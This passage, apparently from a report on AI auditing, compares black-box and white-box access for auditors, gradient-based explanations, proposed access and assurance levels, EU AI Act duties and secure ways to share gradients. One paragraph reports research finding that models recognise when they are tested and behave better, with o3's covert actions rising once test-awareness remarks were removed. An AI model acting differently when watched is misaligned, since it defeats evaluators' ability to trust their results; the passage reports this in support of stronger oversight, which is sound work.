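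The amount of computation required is still the main obstacle for large models. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock and colleagues expect that zero-knowledge proofs and similar tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale.

### Do auditors need gradients?

Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should have access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, partly to help explain its decisions. An auditor who can only query the model has to attribute a decision to input features by changing the input and watching the output. They write that such methods are often misleading, can fail to identify which features caused the output, and can let a provider manipulate the result. White-box access lets the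 auditor also use gradient methods and connect a decision to the model's internal steps.

Auditors also want gradients to help them search for inputs that make the model fail. The gradient shows which small change to an input would push the output most strongly towards a failure, and an auditor can follow it step by step until the model fails. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box searches use a large number of queries to estimate this same gradient, which white-box access would provide directly.

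Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, replied on her blog mathbabe in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She uses all the historical data she can get, which show how the system treated real people, instead of inventing test inputs. She thinks an audit has to establish whether something is going wrong, and that finding the cause is a job for the engineers who will fix it. If a system consistently passes a well-designed set of discrimination tests, she doesn't care what its reasoning looks like. She agrees that black-box explanations are often unreliable, but only because she thinks explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense".

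O'Neil is right about outcomes. An auditor can use past decisions to check whether a credit model refuses more applicants from one group than from another with similar repayment records. A gradient would add little, because the model might have a zero gradient with respect to ethnicity and still refuse one group far more often by relying on postcode. Past decisions are also hard to rig, since the provider made them before it knew what the auditor would test.

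Her audits still need more than an API. She gets the historical data from the companies or from regulators who can demand it. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access and also want auditors to have it, so the two sides disagree less than the titles suggest.

Historical data can't show for certain how a model will treat people unlike past applicants. Suppose that one credit model relies on income and another on postcode, and that every past applicant from a poor postcode had a low income. Both models would have made the same decisions, but they would disagree about the first well-paid applicant from a poor postcode. Either the gradients or a query with the postcode changed would have revealed this difference in advance. For a credit model with 23 features, this is an argument for testing more inputs, but not necessarily for white-box access.

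Gradients matter more when a model has too many inputs to change one at a time, or when the auditor is looking for a rare failure. In these cases, Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument. An audit of past decisions can't find a failure that has never occurred, and random queries are unlikely to trigger it. A gradient search may find it, although an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the model is safe.

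Their claim about the accuracy of explanations is weaker. Changing an input and running the model again measures the causal effect of that change exactly. Errors come from drawing wider conclusions from the result, which can happen with gradients too. Still, white-box access can't make an auditor worse off, since it includes the ability to send queries. In *Pando*, when a model's stated reasons were false, gradients helped identify the fields it used.

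O'Neil's remark that explanations are nonsense goes too far when applied to the slopes of a credit model, because anyone with the parameters can calculate and check them. An applicant who wants to know how much debt to pay off can't learn that from an audit showing a low overall rate of discrimination.

### Levels of access in 2026

Much of the debate since then has been about whether outside evaluators can test the most capable general-purpose models for dangerous abilities. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for such testing, AL1 to AL3. The last column of the table adds the explanation methods from earlier sections that each level would permit.

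| Level | Access to the model | Explanation methods it permits |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, the model's written reasoning, and versions with fewer safeguards | Removing parts of the input and repeating the query |
| AL2 | Also log-probabilities, control over sampling, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Also leave-one-out scores without repeated sampling |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and logits in full | Also gradients, Integrated Gradients and RelP |

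The levels also cover documentation and time. AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. In practice, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think developers can already provide AL2, but wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Gradients were therefore the only thing this kind of explanation needs that evaluators of closed models did not get.

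*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a second scale, which has a similar name but measures how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, the lowest of its four assurance levels, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-4, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say AAL-1 matches the best current practice and recommend it for frontier AI in general, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. An auditor with gradients could still provide only low assurance, for example if nobody had verified that the gradients came from the deployed model.

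*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the security risks of such access. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It adopts the three access levels and rates the risk of several kinds of harm for each of several kinds of access. Permission to read a model's internals carries a high risk of model theft. Ordinary queries carry a medium risk, because a customer can train a copy on the replies. Permission to change the internals carries the most risk overall.

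Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are indicative, and they don't separately rate returning gradients while keeping the weights on the provider's servers. Charnock and colleagues cite Milli and colleagues as evidence that activations and gradients could let evaluators recover parameters. That evidence is strong for small networks but weak for a model with billions of parameters, since the theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer and the measured advantage had already shrunk to about tenfold for ResNet-18.

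In May 2026, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and AVERI, an AI auditing institute, argued for deeper access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*. Their main concern is that models can recognise when they are being tested and then behave better. When researchers removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Evaluators can't edit a model's reasoning in this way through ordinary queries.

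Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have every kind of access that a developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo Research provides such evaluations and so stands to benefit, but the experiment supports its point about tests that a model can recognise. Its proposal gives less support to gradient explanations, because the minimum access it recommends includes activations and fine-tuning but doesn't mention gradients.

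The developers' own position is more cautious. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, accepts that outside assessors need "appropriate access", which varies with the purpose of the assessment. But it says developers should provide only the minimum information necessary and protect training data and model weights. The minimum needed for an explanation could include a gradient, so this position leaves room for a developer to keep the weights, run the backward pass itself and send the assessor the gradient.

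### What EU law requires

Hurel and colleagues summarise the duties that the EU's AI Act creates. AI systems in high-risk uses must undergo a conformity assessment, carried out by the provider or a designated body. Providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must evaluate dangerous capabilities, test the models against attack, and assess the systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail on these providers' duties, and companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources, including access to internal components where appropriate.

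According to Apollo Research, Appendix 3.4 of the Code provides that a developer's in-house evaluators should have access to activations, gradients and logits, as appropriate. The Code also requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. On this reading, AL1 is the minimum, so a company could sometimes comply without giving outsiders any gradients, although AL1 may not always be enough.

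The rules for general-purpose models don't help the lender, because its provider sells a credit model. Casper and colleagues note that people in the EU harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, but they don't describe a right to any particular kind of explanation. A lender that wants slopes should therefore ask for them in its contract. The contract should specify the output (preferably the log-odds), the units of each feature, and the range over which the slopes hold.

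### Running gradients without handing over the weights

A provider can let an auditor use a model's gradients while keeping the weights on its own servers. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access. The auditor sends instructions through a special API, the provider's computers run them on the model, and the auditor receives the results. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 already worked somewhat like this, because customers could have the company adjust the model's parameters without seeing them.

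In a more flexible version, the auditor gets a mock model and mock data to practise on, writes a program that runs on them, and submits it to run on the real model. Suppose an auditor wants to know which of ten fields in a loan application matter to a language model. The program could score the fields as the gradient tool in *Pando* did and return only the ten scores. If the application has 100 tokens and each embedding has 4,000 numbers, the full gradient has 400,000 slopes, so someone trying to copy the model would learn far less from the ten scores.

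Providers need to choose carefully what they return. Casper and colleagues warn that withholding the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for security. Returning a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, but returning the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters. They suggest a procedure for developers to object to a particular request and have someone else settle the dispute.

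Some audits need more freedom than an API allows, because the auditor may have to see one result before choosing the next computation. For such cases, Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms on the developer's premises, where auditors have unrestricted access but may not take anything with them. They compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Travel and supervision make on-site access expensive, but the provider doesn't have to anticipate every request.

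Hurel and colleagues list further protections. Secure enclaves, isolated areas of a processor, can hold the weights during computation, and no-export environments prevent users from copying files out. Providers can log each session, limit it to the agreed tests, and make credentials expire automatically. Contracts can require auditors to destroy data afterwards. These measures resemble the rules for financial auditors, who also see commercial secrets and face penalties for leaking or profiting from them.

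An auditor in a secure room can check which model is running, but a remote auditor who submits a program has to trust the provider to run it on the right model. The applicant faces the same problem, and a commitment to the deployed weights would help in both cases. Until proofs become practical for large models, a remote auditor can compare some of the returned gradients with changes in the public API's outputs, provided that the API returns log-probabilities and accepts numerical inputs that the auditor can vary. If a language model returns only text, the auditor has no comparably direct check, which strengthens the case for on-site inspection.
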